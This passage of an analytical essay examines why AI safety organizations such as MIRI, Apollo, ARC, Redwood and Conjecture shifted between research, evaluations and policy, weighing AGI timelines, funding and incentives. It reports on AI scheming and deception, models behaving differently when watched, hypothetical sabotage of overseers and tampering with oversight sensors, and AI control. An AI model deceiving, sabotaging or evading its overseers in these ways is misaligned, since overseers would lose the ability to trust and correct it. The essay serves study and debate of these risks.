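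Ammann also gives a reason for the change that Dalrymple did not mention. The original programme aimed to demonstrate gatekeepers so convincingly that people would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind them, but "timely international consensus" on this had become less likely. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, which does not depend on everyone agreeing. "Timely" is ambiguous in the same way as MIRI's "in time." Governments may have become less willing to agree, or AI may have left them less time to do so.

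ARIA had become less hopeful about an agreement when it settled on tools in 2026, whereas MIRI had become more hopeful about one between governments when it turned to policy in 2023. The agreements were different, since MIRI wants a halt to dangerous development and ARIA wanted a standard for deployment. But ARIA's example shows that the likelihood of a policy agreement can matter even to an organization that does no policy work. Part of the value of ARIA's research depended on what others would later agree to, so the research became less valuable when agreement looked less likely.

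### Apollo's move away from running evaluations first

Apollo Research moved away from evaluations and toward more basic research, the opposite of the usual story. Its *Scheming research* includes an older study, from December 2024, that tested six frontier models. Several schemed when the researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal, but the study could not establish how often they would scheme without the nudge, or whether their successors would be better or worse.

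Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) argues that a single case of scheming can have several causes, and that larger-scale training may weaken some and strengthen others. For example, a model might deceive a user because it misunderstood an instruction, which a more capable model should do less often. It might also deceive because deception had earned rewards in training, and this problem could get worse with longer training. A researcher who only counted deceptions in today's models could not predict whether deception would become more or less common.

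In May 2026, Apollo Research gave this limitation as its reason for making evaluations its second priority. It now asks whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. It expects future models to be much harder to align than current ones, partly because developers increasingly reward models for completing long tasks. Such training could encourage models to deceive subtly or acquire extra resources when doing so helps complete the task. Apollo is measuring whether misalignment increases with this kind of training.

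MATS's *Apollo Research*, written for trainees, describes the same program, including the study of how future models might become schemers "even though current models are not." Someone who believes that current models are not yet schemers has a reason to study causes and trends, because even a perfect evaluation of a current model would only confirm what they already think.

Apollo says that some of its questions are far easier to study than they were a year earlier, because frontier training now produces natural examples of models reasoning about whether anyone is watching them. It does not say that AGI has come closer than it expected. The DeepMind team made a similar point about behavior that earlier models did not show. For both groups, more capable AI was partly a research opportunity.

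### Evaluations have their own difficulties

Apollo Research's experience suggests that an organization that moves from alignment research to evaluations still faces part of the original problem, even if evaluations look easier. An evaluator has to distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well because it notices the test, and Apollo reports that models appear more aligned when they reason about oversight. For now, researchers can often catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Apollo worries that this reasoning will become harder to read and a less faithful guide to what the model is doing.

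In September 2026 Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading. He proposed steps to take before models learn to hide deception. That is also a deadline, but models could learn to defeat the tests well before AGI.

Another difficulty is that outside evaluators usually become involved late in a model's development. That same month, Apollo Research argued that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble had arisen much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Better science alone would not achieve that, because the companies have to grant the access.

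Apollo has kept its evaluations and still calls them central to its research. Researchers need to observe many models to tell a general trend from one model's quirk, and research on causes should in turn suggest better tests. In May, Apollo only reordered its priorities, so this is the mildest of the four changes.

Apollo's change also only partly counts as one that did not lead to policy work, because Apollo was expanding its governance work too. But it did not present policy as a replacement for research.

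### Failed tests and changed deadlines

| Case | Did the earlier work fail a test? | What did faster AI change? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | Yes, though poor execution may explain it | Nothing that Redwood mentioned | Failed test |
| DeepMind's team | Yes, against a simpler method | Made early results more valuable and gave the team new behavior to study | Both, but mostly a failed test |
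| ARIA | No, since the work never began | Made the specialised AI seem redundant and made early results more valuable | Changed deadline |
| Apollo | No, but its evaluations could not predict future models | Provided examples to study and made tests less trustworthy | Neither; the limits of a method |

ARIA is the only one of the four that would clearly have acted differently if AI had advanced more slowly, because the only reason Dalrymple gave for stopping the selection was the run of surprising models. The DeepMind team says it would have wanted a more practical approach even with 20 years left, and nothing Redwood wrote about the injury project depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. It is less clear whether Apollo would have acted differently. Slower progress would have given it more time to study scheming, but fewer natural examples.

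The explanation "AI advanced faster than we expected" can therefore mean several things. It can mean that a project will not finish in time, as MIRI's leaders believed about their own research. At ARIA it mostly meant that others would do the work anyway, and at DeepMind and Apollo it partly meant that researchers could now observe what they could previously only imagine. Counting all of these as evidence of shrinking timelines would overestimate how often organizations ran out of time.

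MIRI looked for other research to do after its main program failed in 2020, but that was only one case. Redwood and the DeepMind team also moved on to more technical work after their own failed tests. Together, the three cases make it less likely that a failed program is enough to turn an organization toward policy.

The comparison is not quite fair, because some of these groups had little freedom to make policy their main work. DeepMind's team belongs to a company and chooses problems that suit people who are good at studying the insides of networks. ARIA exists to fund research. Apollo had more choice because it was independent and had a policy opening, but it expanded its policy work without giving up research. Its example suggests that a policy opening may lead an organization to do more policy work without necessarily displacing research that the staff still believe in.

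## Does a shorter deadline favor policy over research?

The idea that short timelines push alignment organizations into policy depends on three premises: alignment research takes many years, and much of it has to happen in sequence; policy can delay AGI by years; and policy can do this in time, while research cannot finish in time. An organization that accepts all three has good reason to move people from research to policy when AGI starts to seem closer. But someone who expects AGI in three years can still reject any of them.

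### Research that has to happen in sequence

More people can speed up some research but not all of it. Ten teams can test ten ways of monitoring a model in the same year. But even with a larger staff, ARC would still have had to decide that sampling was the standard to beat before it could ask whether a method beats sampling on random networks.

The simple model of the deadline shows why the order matters. Suppose AGI is three years away and a solution takes 40 years on average. The middle column below treats the solution as a single discovery that could come in any year. The last column divides the 40 years into five steps averaging 8 years each, and no step can begin until the previous one is finished.

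| Time gained | Chance of success, single discovery | Chance of success, five steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0.005% |
| A 2-year delay | 12% | 0.05% |
| A 30-year halt | 56% | 40% |

If alignment needs decades of sequential work, research has practically no chance of finishing in three years, which is the usual reason for turning to policy. But it would still have practically no chance with a two-year delay. Someone who believes alignment needs that long therefore has to aim for a halt that lasts decades, as MIRI does. A shorter pause might still help AI companies apply the methods they already have.

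Nobody knows how much of alignment research has to be done in sequence, because the necessary steps usually become clear only afterward. MIRI's view that alignment could take several generations fits the last column. Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance that ARC achieves its ambitious goals is closer to the middle column.

### How much time policy could buy

Christiano agrees that more time would help but doubts that anyone can get much of it. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very challenging even after dramatic evidence of severe risk, and that he considers such a delay less likely than not.

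Christiano also expects any extra time to be chaotic. Suppose a company catches its newest model sabotaging its overseers, and governments respond with an 18-month pause. The people who understand the problem best would probably spend much of that time investigating the incident, briefing officials and searching other models for the same behavior. AI would help with some of this, but he thinks its strategic and conceptual work might still be "slop" that only looks good in the short term. Even if an AI found a real solution, people might not understand it quickly enough to trust it.

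Christiano concludes that people should do some of the thinking beforehand. One objection is that this is premature, since nobody knows what future AI will look like or how today's methods will fail. He answers that his best guess about advanced AI, from a 2016 essay, still describes AI in 2026 well. He expects AI to change less, if anything, before it is broadly superhuman than it has in the past ten years. He also doubts that watching current methods fail would teach researchers much. In his view, a model that hacks an outside company to earn reward and one that tries to take over a government could differ mainly in how capable they are.

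Christiano sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down, so ARC's work guards against a failure he considers unlikely. MIRI (2025), by contrast, expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to kill everyone if anybody builds it with techniques like today's. Its reply to Christiano is essentially that no research will finish in time without a halt, however well people prepare. Someone who believes this would see little value in another 18 months and might reasonably prefer a small chance of a very long halt.

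If Christiano is right about delays, MIRI's plan is unlikely to work, because it needs a halt of several decades, which must be less likely than one of four years. But this doesn't show that MIRI should return to research. MIRI already considers its policy work very unlikely to succeed and pursues it because the alternatives look worse. Christiano also says that longer delays are possible and that he is not judging the value of preparing for them. The two sides could agree on when AGI will arrive and still make opposite choices, because they disagree about how much time is necessary and how much is available.

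### Laws and treaties are slow too

Governments can agree quickly on some dangers. In 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, they signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It took effect in 1989. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and had still not entered into force more than 25 years later. A single government can act within days, but its orders bind only companies within its jurisdiction.

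An international halt would also need preparation. In late 2025, MIRI reported that its governance team had mostly studied broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used to develop frontier AI. It had published a draft treaty but was only beginning to work out specifics, including what laws would require tamper-proof checks on how people use AI chips and what engineers could do next to make such checks possible. Some of this work is sequential too, since someone has to work out how to carry out inspections before negotiators can rely on them.

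MIRI wants to have detailed proposals ready for politicians who become willing to act. Christiano has a similar reason for doing theory now. If a crisis will leave little time to think, people should do the slow work before it starts. His argument therefore supports preparing for policy as well as research, for example by developing a method for inspecting data centers as well as a theory of neural networks.

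A shorter deadline has two opposite effects on the value of policy work. In the single-discovery version of the model, a delay of any given length adds about 1.5 times as much to the chance of success when AGI is 3 years away as when it is 20 years away. But governments would have 17 fewer years to agree on the delay. If that cuts their chance of agreeing in time by more than about a third, the shorter deadline makes policy work less valuable overall.

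A shorter deadline could still make policy the better choice, because it hurts research more than policy. Suppose that a campaign has a 30% chance of securing a 30-year halt if AGI is 20 years away, but only a 20% chance if AGI is 3 years away. In both cases, the campaign adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment, provided that somebody else continues the research. Without a halt, research has a 39% chance of solving alignment in 20 years and a 7% chance in 3, so policy is the better choice under the shorter deadline even though it is no more promising than before. If the campaign could win only a two-year delay, it would add about 1 point, and research would remain the better choice.

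### When AI does the research

These figures assume that research continues at a human pace. If AI makes it ten times faster during a two-year delay, the chance of success in the single-discovery version rises from 7% to 44%, rather than to 12%. A short delay would then be very valuable, as would the policy work that secured it. But some of today's research would lose value, because AI could later repeat it much faster.

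The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in a 2025 essay, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He wants AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He expects such an AI to be easier to align than a superintelligence because it would be much weaker. He wants to avoid a situation in which AI accelerates its own development while safety work still depends on a few slow humans.

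Carlsmith names three conditions for success:

- Evaluation. People must be able to tell good alignment research from bad. Otherwise they may train the AI to produce work that merely impresses them.
- Scheming. People must either prevent the AI from secretly working against them or get good research out of it anyway. A scheming AI could sabotage its results or withhold its best ideas.
- Resources. Somebody has to provide enough time, computing power, staff and data. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from and few experts to correct it.

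He thinks failure on any of these is worryingly plausible. The last condition also connects automated research to policy, because Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rush through a huge amount of alignment research while AI is rapidly improving itself. He therefore still wants people to slow AI development, but he does not want to rely on a long global pause because he doubts that anyone can achieve one. This puts him between MIRI and Christiano. He hopes that a modest delay combined with a large amount of AI labor will be enough, though neither would be on its own.

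### Which research people can check

How much AI can help depends on the kind of research. Research is easiest to check when it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model deceives its users. Experiments and mathematical proofs take more judgment, but Carlsmith thinks scientists have a good record of evaluating them. He is most worried about conceptual research, such as identifying new ways that AI could become dangerous, clarifying what an agent is, and choosing an overall safety strategy. People can't settle these questions by experiment or proof, and they often continue to disagree after arguing about them.

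He does not count every new idea as conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity changed how physicists think about space and time, but it also made predictions that they could test. If an AI proposed a comparable theory of how training shapes a model's goals, researchers could test that theory too.

Carlsmith would automate the checkable research first and then use it to get better at judging the rest. For example, AI could run thousands of experiments on whether people reach the truth more often when they watch two AIs argue opposite sides. If these debates helped on questions with known answers, people might cautiously use them on questions without known answers. Checkable work also helps if the AI might be scheming, because people can test the result without trusting the AI. Carlsmith would use a scheming AI this way only temporarily, if at all.

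There is already some evidence that AI can do the alignment research that is easiest to automate. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception. Their best method against deception improved a model's safety scores without harming its abilities, and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. It also outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. But the agents could use benchmarks to check whether they were succeeding, and Carlsmith expected automation to be easiest in that situation.

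Somebody has to judge whether an advanced AI is safe enough to use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated research could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong answer, even if the AI is not scheming. They worry about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so errors go unnoticed. One such task is choosing what to measure. They note that nobody can safely give an advanced AI the opportunity to cause serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty, and decide how much that reveals about the danger.

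Carlsmith accepts that this final judgment is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without a major conceptual advance that they can't test. If so, a short deadline would strengthen the case for experimental work that AI can soon speed up. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right, faster research may not bring people much closer to knowing whether an AI is safe.

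### What AI's mathematical results show about theory

AI may help theoretical alignment research meet a short deadline, though theory once seemed the kind of alignment research least able to do so. According to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, declared in September 2026 that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields.

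The clearest example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve it but had discovered a new related result. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

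AI has also become much faster at putting known proofs into a form that computers can check. Mathematicians began a multi-year project in 2024 to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete version in 11 days.

These results are good news for the parts of alignment theory that consist of precise problems. ARC works on some of these, such as estimating the output of random networks, and Christiano is hiring someone to automate as much of ARC's work as possible. A mathematical question that would once have taken ARC's small staff years might now take months.

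But the Riemann hypothesis was a precise question before anyone tried to answer it with AI. Experts had already carefully examined a formal version in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in the Lean programming language. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers describe how they confirmed that Alpöge's 17 million lines of code prove exactly that statement. Several independent programs checked the proof. The volunteers could therefore be confident in the proof without understanding it, but the checks do not show why it works, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

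Nobody has written down a comparable statement for alignment, a theorem that, once proved, would guarantee that an AI does what its users intend. The loophole in the first version of ARC's matching sampling principle shows how easily a definition can go wrong. An AI could have used it to prove that version correctly, and a proof checker would have accepted the proof. People had to notice that the statement did not express what ARC wanted.

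In the discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter gave an example from aviation. Aircraft had flown into the ground while their autopilots met their specifications. Engineers could verify this, but it was the wrong test of safety because pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing. People couldn't describe the problem properly until researchers from another field introduced the idea of "mode confusion".

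Proving and defining overlap. Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant subjects. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. AI may therefore be able to help invent concepts as well as use them. But mathematicians can test a new concept by whether it helps prove a theorem they already care about, while alignment researchers often have to decide what to prove.

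AI could still speed up that decision. A researcher could propose a definition of honesty and ask an AI to find a dishonest system that satisfies it. ARC's researchers already test a proposed method by looking for a plausible story in which it fails. Counterexamples from an AI would help them reject bad definitions sooner, but someone would still have to recognize a good one.

Understanding the results may take longer than producing them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that groups of mathematicians can interpret AI proofs afterward, as they have with enormous human ones. That may be fine for the Riemann hypothesis, where a delay creates no emergency. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the proof's ideas to take years. People relying on an alignment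 theorem might not need to understand its proof, but they would have to understand its statement and assumptions before using it to decide whether an AI is safe.

How far these abilities extend is also uncertain. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, AI could prove the theorems in an alignment program long before it could help choose the program's direction.

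### Forecasts and agreements in late 2026

Forecasts of AGI differ by more than a decade. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Some of the difference arises because these are different milestones. But a treaty or theory that needs ten years would be ready before the survey's date and not before Legg's. The survey is also three years old, and forecasters have recently underestimated AI in mathematics. According to Williams, before Alpöge's proof one group of forecasters saw only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

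An organization unsure which forecast is right should not automatically plan for the earliest one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* recommends considering how likely each timeline is and how much good the organization could do if that timeline proved correct. Very short timelines have been neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But longer ones give organizations time to gather resources and understand the situation better, so their work might accomplish more.

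Governments had not agreed on any limit on how capable AI may become. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks, but they did not restrict what anyone may build. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define what risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These promises are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds, so the promises fall far short of the halt MIRI wants.

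### Which assumptions favor which work

A shorter deadline favors policy if research needs much more time than remains and governments could delay AGI long enough to finish it. Policy can be the better choice even if an agreement is unlikely, as long as research is even less likely to succeed without one. MIRI's choice to favor policy makes sense on these assumptions. It makes much less sense for an organization that expects governments to delay AGI by only a year or two, unless it also thinks AI can do the remaining research in that time.

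If delays will be short and chaotic, a shorter deadline can favor certain kinds of research, especially programs that can produce results soon, have precise problems that AI can work on, or would make a later delay more useful. ARC's program has some of these advantages. The older work on agent foundations has fewer, because much of it consists of finding the right concepts.

A deadline only a year or two away may favor neither a treaty nor a new theory, because both could take too long. People working on either might do more good by improving the monitoring and testing that AI companies already use. Someone who shares Christiano's worry that companies will apply these methods badly could respond to shorter timelines by joining a company's safety team.

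The date of AGI therefore cannot by itself explain why an organization chose policy. The choice must also have depended on how much time the organization thought its research needed and how much time it thought governments could provide.

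## Did money, hiring or social incentives drive the changes?

An organization may change course because donors, customers, recruits or colleagues reward some kinds of work more than others. This can happen without its leaders feeling any pressure, because well-rewarded work can gradually come to seem more important. The order of events is a rough test of whether money caused a change. If it did, then before the leaders made the decision, the organization should have been losing income from its old work or have had good reason to expect more from the new work.

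### MIRI's income and its decisions

MIRI was well funded when it gave up its main research program. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large supporter of AI safety work, gave $903,000, and other donors gave about $1.1 million. MIRI reported these sums in the same post in which it announced that the program had failed. It held no fundraiser that winter because it had already received so much and wanted firmer plans before it approached donors again.

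| Year | Money | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $6.4 million in gifts; spending peaked at $7.7 million | Gave up the main research program |
| 2021–2022 | Major gifts in 2021; spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022 | Looked for other research |
| 2023 | No fundraiser | Turned to policy and communication |
| 2024 | $16 million in reserves at the end of the year | Hired new teams |
| 2025 | $3.4 million raised toward a goal of $6 million | Continued the policy strategy |
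| 2026 | $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor | Planned to hire more people |

MIRI began to scale back its research in late 2020, and its spending reached its lowest point two years later. The budget shrank because MIRI was doing less research, so a shortage of money did not end the research.

At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its research in 2019 would support its new strategy. It would have had a much better idea if those funders had privately asked for policy work. MIRI warned that it might have to change its plans drastically if it could not raise enough money. It was also hopeful about fundraising, because the case for policy was simpler and less technical than the case for its research had been. That hope may have made the decision easier, but MIRI's leaders were still taking a financial risk.

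MIRI learned how donors felt about its new strategy in December 2025, when it held its first fundraiser in six years. According to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The 155 donors who had given before provided 62% of that $1.8 million, so many past supporters accepted the new strategy. But the total was 57% of the goal and would have paid for about half a year of work.

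The anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026 to cover the rest of the fundraiser's goal, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterward. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. They arrived about three years after MIRI turned to policy.

Money probably mattered to MIRI in a different way. The gifts it received in 2020 and 2021 let it spend two years looking for a new plan without having to please donors. A charity with six months of cash would have had to choose a plan donors already recognized. The 2026 gifts may likewise help the policy strategy last, because MIRI had expected to spend much of that year raising funds.

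A charity's income is also an unreliable guide to what donors think of its research or policy work, because it depends partly on asset prices. MIRI has historically received a lot of money from people with cryptocurrency fortunes when prices were high, and it suspects that falling prices hurt its 2025 fundraiser. Its reserves lasted longer than expected in 2024 partly because the stock market did well.

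### Redwood, ARC and ARIA

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $10 million in 2021, when Redwood had almost no track record beyond its founders' reputations. By early 2023 Redwood had received just over $21 million in known grants, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. About a third of the total paid for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for several AI safety groups.

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, also granted Redwood $6.6 million, but the exchange collapsed in November 2022 and Redwood never received the money. Redwood had publicly judged its injury classifier a failure two months earlier, so the loss can't explain that judgment. It may have contributed to the shrinking of Redwood's research team from 15 people at its peak to 10, and to Redwood's move from interpretability to AI control during 2023. But control was not an obvious way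 to attract donors, because Redwood was still developing the idea and few funders were probably asking for it.

Redwood was unusually close to its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Many Open Philanthropy employees worked in the Constellation office, and one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Redwood therefore had less need than most groups to impress its funder with publications. The closeness also meant that Open Philanthropy could influence Redwood's research informally, and outsiders would have no record of it.

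After finishing their first paper on control, Redwood's leaders seriously considered dissolving the organization. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt planned to publicize control and then join AI companies. Greenblatt recalls that when employees asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was "Not at all." The leaders eventually decided to stay independent. People who mainly wanted to keep an organization alive would hardly have made such a plan. AI companies pay much better, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt's reason for joining them was that the companies would be the ones using control, so the two could put the safeguards into practice there.

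ARC's hiring pause in January 2024 is less informative, because a small group may stop hiring for lack of money or because its researchers have no time to train newcomers. The evaluation team had already left, so the pause could not have caused that separation. ARC expected to resume hiring. The pause may have kept it small, but it did not change the subject of the research. Christiano also moved against the pull of AI companies when he left a senior position at OpenAI in 2021 to start ARC.

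ARIA moved £18 million from specialised AI to mathematical tools without changing the amount, so a shortage of money cannot explain the move.

### Conjecture and its investors

Commercial pressure is most plausible at Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in late 2021. It raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists, and grew from 4 people to at least 22. Venture capitalists normally expect a company to become very profitable, but alignment research has no obvious customers.

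Two anonymous critics reported in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) that Conjecture had tried to raise money for alignment research from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. That attempt largely failed, and Conjecture turned more toward venture capital. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a speech transcription service. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products.

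Conjecture's research focus also shifted in November 2022, from interpretability and concepts for understanding language models to cognitive emulation, the company's attempt to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps. Lee Sharkey and many of the other interpretability researchers left after this change, so hiring did not cause the shift.

Conjecture seems to have changed course more because its early research program failed than because it was following its investors. One defender of the company recalled that it had been unhappy with the speed and quality of its early work, and had then started a new project about every two weeks in search of a promising one. Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" that relied on outdated information, but agreed that its research output had been weak.

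The defender also asked how the critics knew the investors cared mainly about profit, since people who had worked at Conjecture described them as sympathetic to its mission. Another commenter answered that it was reasonable to assume venture capitalists wanted a profit without strong evidence otherwise. Neither had seen what Conjecture promised its investors.

Conjecture's failed fundraising explains its products better than it explains cognitive emulation. The critics thought emulation was extremely ambitious and doubted it was feasible, so it was a strange choice for a company that needed revenue soon. Perhaps investors liked the idea of AI whose reasoning customers could follow, but nobody has published evidence of that. Leahy led the venture-funded company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence.

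### Progress that is easy to show

Incentives can also work without anybody offering money for a particular change. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, describes how this happens in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He thinks most alignment researchers work on problems where progress is easy, whether or not those problems matter. He compares the field to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

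Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on ARC's problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She learns why it is hard, realizes she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on having AIs debate each other, produces some small results, and feels he is making progress. Funders can see Bob's results, but nobody can easily measure whether they make AI safer. Bob keeps getting grants and stays in the field, and after many such cases, most of the field is doing work like his.

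Everyone in this story can be honest, but Wentworth adds a less flattering story about a third researcher, Carol, who notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She finds a justification only afterward, for example that the easier work will help a little or that near-term AI will solve the rest. If someone argued her out of one justification, she would just find another.

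Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. Much of the field's new talent has come from university clubs for effective altruism, and he thinks typical science undergraduates lack the technical background to get started on the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and training of a physics postdoc, and keep them somewhat apart from the existing field so that they would seek each other's approval.

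Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. Researchers who work on monitoring and control disagree. They think such methods could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can prove in advance that they will. He acknowledges that the selection process would favor easy problems even if those problems were the right ones to work on. So even if the process explains why a topic became popular, the topic may still be important.

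### Safety research inside AI companies

Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, worries more about the influence of power and prestige than about the appeal of easy results. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers did much to speed up AI while believing, or at least saying, that they were making it safer.

According to Ngo, the trouble began when researchers started to justify projects by their expected effects on the world. The future is so uncertain that a clever person can find a scenario in which almost any project helps. Someone who wants to work at a leading company tends to notice the scenarios in which that job reduces risk. The community was also reluctant to criticize powerful people, so it rarely challenged these justifications.

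Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano and others saw it as a first step toward supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Ngo thinks most of the later steps never came, while the first one helped turn language models into useful products. Another example is WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. One argument for it, that a model able to look things up would be more honest, attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. Ngo reports that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

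He is especially critical of the "overhang" argument that if developers hold back now, unused computing power or ideas will build up and AI will later improve in a sudden, dangerous jump. Researchers have used this argument to defend faster progress today, but each of them assumes that some other input, such as the supply of chips, will still limit AI later. If safety researchers find reasons to speed up every input, nothing will be left to slow AI down.

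Ngo's best evidence about motives concerns his own. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once strongly downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, apparently because he feared alienating OpenAI. People rarely volunteer such motives, so his account of himself is credible, but it is much weaker evidence about colleagues whose reasons he has to guess.

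### Replies from other researchers

In reply to Ngo, Sam Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced AI at Anthropic, accepted that alignment work had often made AI more commercially valuable. He thought this was almost inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. A model that ignores instructions, for example, is both unsafe and hard to sell. The work was worthwhile if the gain in safety outweighed the acceleration, and Marks thought Ngo had assumed that the gain was close to nothing. He pointed out that current models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, and that people can still read much of their reasoning.

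Marks also defended visible progress, which bears on Wentworth's argument. He thinks practical applications help researchers distinguish real insights from illusory ones, and that people who rely on their own sense of which ideas are deep may just be following an intellectual fashion. He would also study a simple method thoroughly before a complicated one, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the complicated part helped. DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes is a good example.

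Marks has an obvious stake in the question, but his views cannot simply be a product of where he works. He wrote that some safety researchers at AI companies should perhaps leave for outside organizations such as METR or Redwood, a conclusion an employer would not want its staff to draw.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, mostly agreed with Ngo about the incentives but doubted that integrity could overcome them. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published none of this and continued its theoretical work. Kulveit says it received almost no credit for this restraint and had trouble keeping staff and getting funding until 2025. If the group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer.

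He thinks money usually leads people to do harm by gradually shifting their beliefs until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful. Intelligent people, in his view, just produce better justifications. If he is right, asking an organization's leaders whether money influenced them would reveal little, even if they answered honestly.

Other commenters disagreed about which choices bring status. One complained that the community respects people from AI companies more than people from MIRI. Oliver Habryka, who organizes events in the field, replied that having worked on capabilities at such a company counts seriously against someone in his immediate circle. A researcher could therefore gain respect by joining a company, leaving one or refusing to join. Unless we know whose respect the researcher wanted, we can attribute any of these choices to "social incentives" after the fact.

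Researchers also imitate prestigious organizations. A commenter thought that many junior researchers had taken up AI control because Redwood was doing it, without understanding Redwood's reasons. On short grants and in training programs, they were expected to start experiments almost immediately, when they might have done better to read for six weeks first. Such imitation could turn one organization's change of course into a trend, but it doesn't explain why Redwood changed first.

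### Which changes these arguments fit

MIRI resembles Alice more than Bob. It worked on a hard problem, decided it was not succeeding and moved to policy. If Wentworth is right, a sincere group whose program fails may leave research altogether, and the groups that remain will be working on easier topics. MIRI's case also fits Ngo's argument poorly. MIRI kept its research private, which hurt its reputation somewhat, and then campaigned against the companies that Ngo thinks other researchers were trying to please.

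Unlike Bob, Redwood declared its own published result a failure. A group that cared mainly about visible progress could have kept the positive tone of its first announcement. But control produces more measurable results than ARC's theory, so the selection process Wentworth describes may help explain why control spread, even if it did not cause Redwood's choice.

ARC looks like an exception to Wentworth's account, because it has kept working on a hard problem for years with few results that outsiders can judge. Christiano's reputation probably made this easier than it would have been for Alice. Wentworth's Carol backs away from much the same problem that ARC illustrates with a diamond in a vault, and ARC has mostly set aside its own answer to that problem while it makes progress on random networks. A critic could say that ARC, too, has switched to an easier problem. ARC argues that it must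 be able to explain random networks before it can explain trained ones, and its success or failure with trained networks will show who is right.

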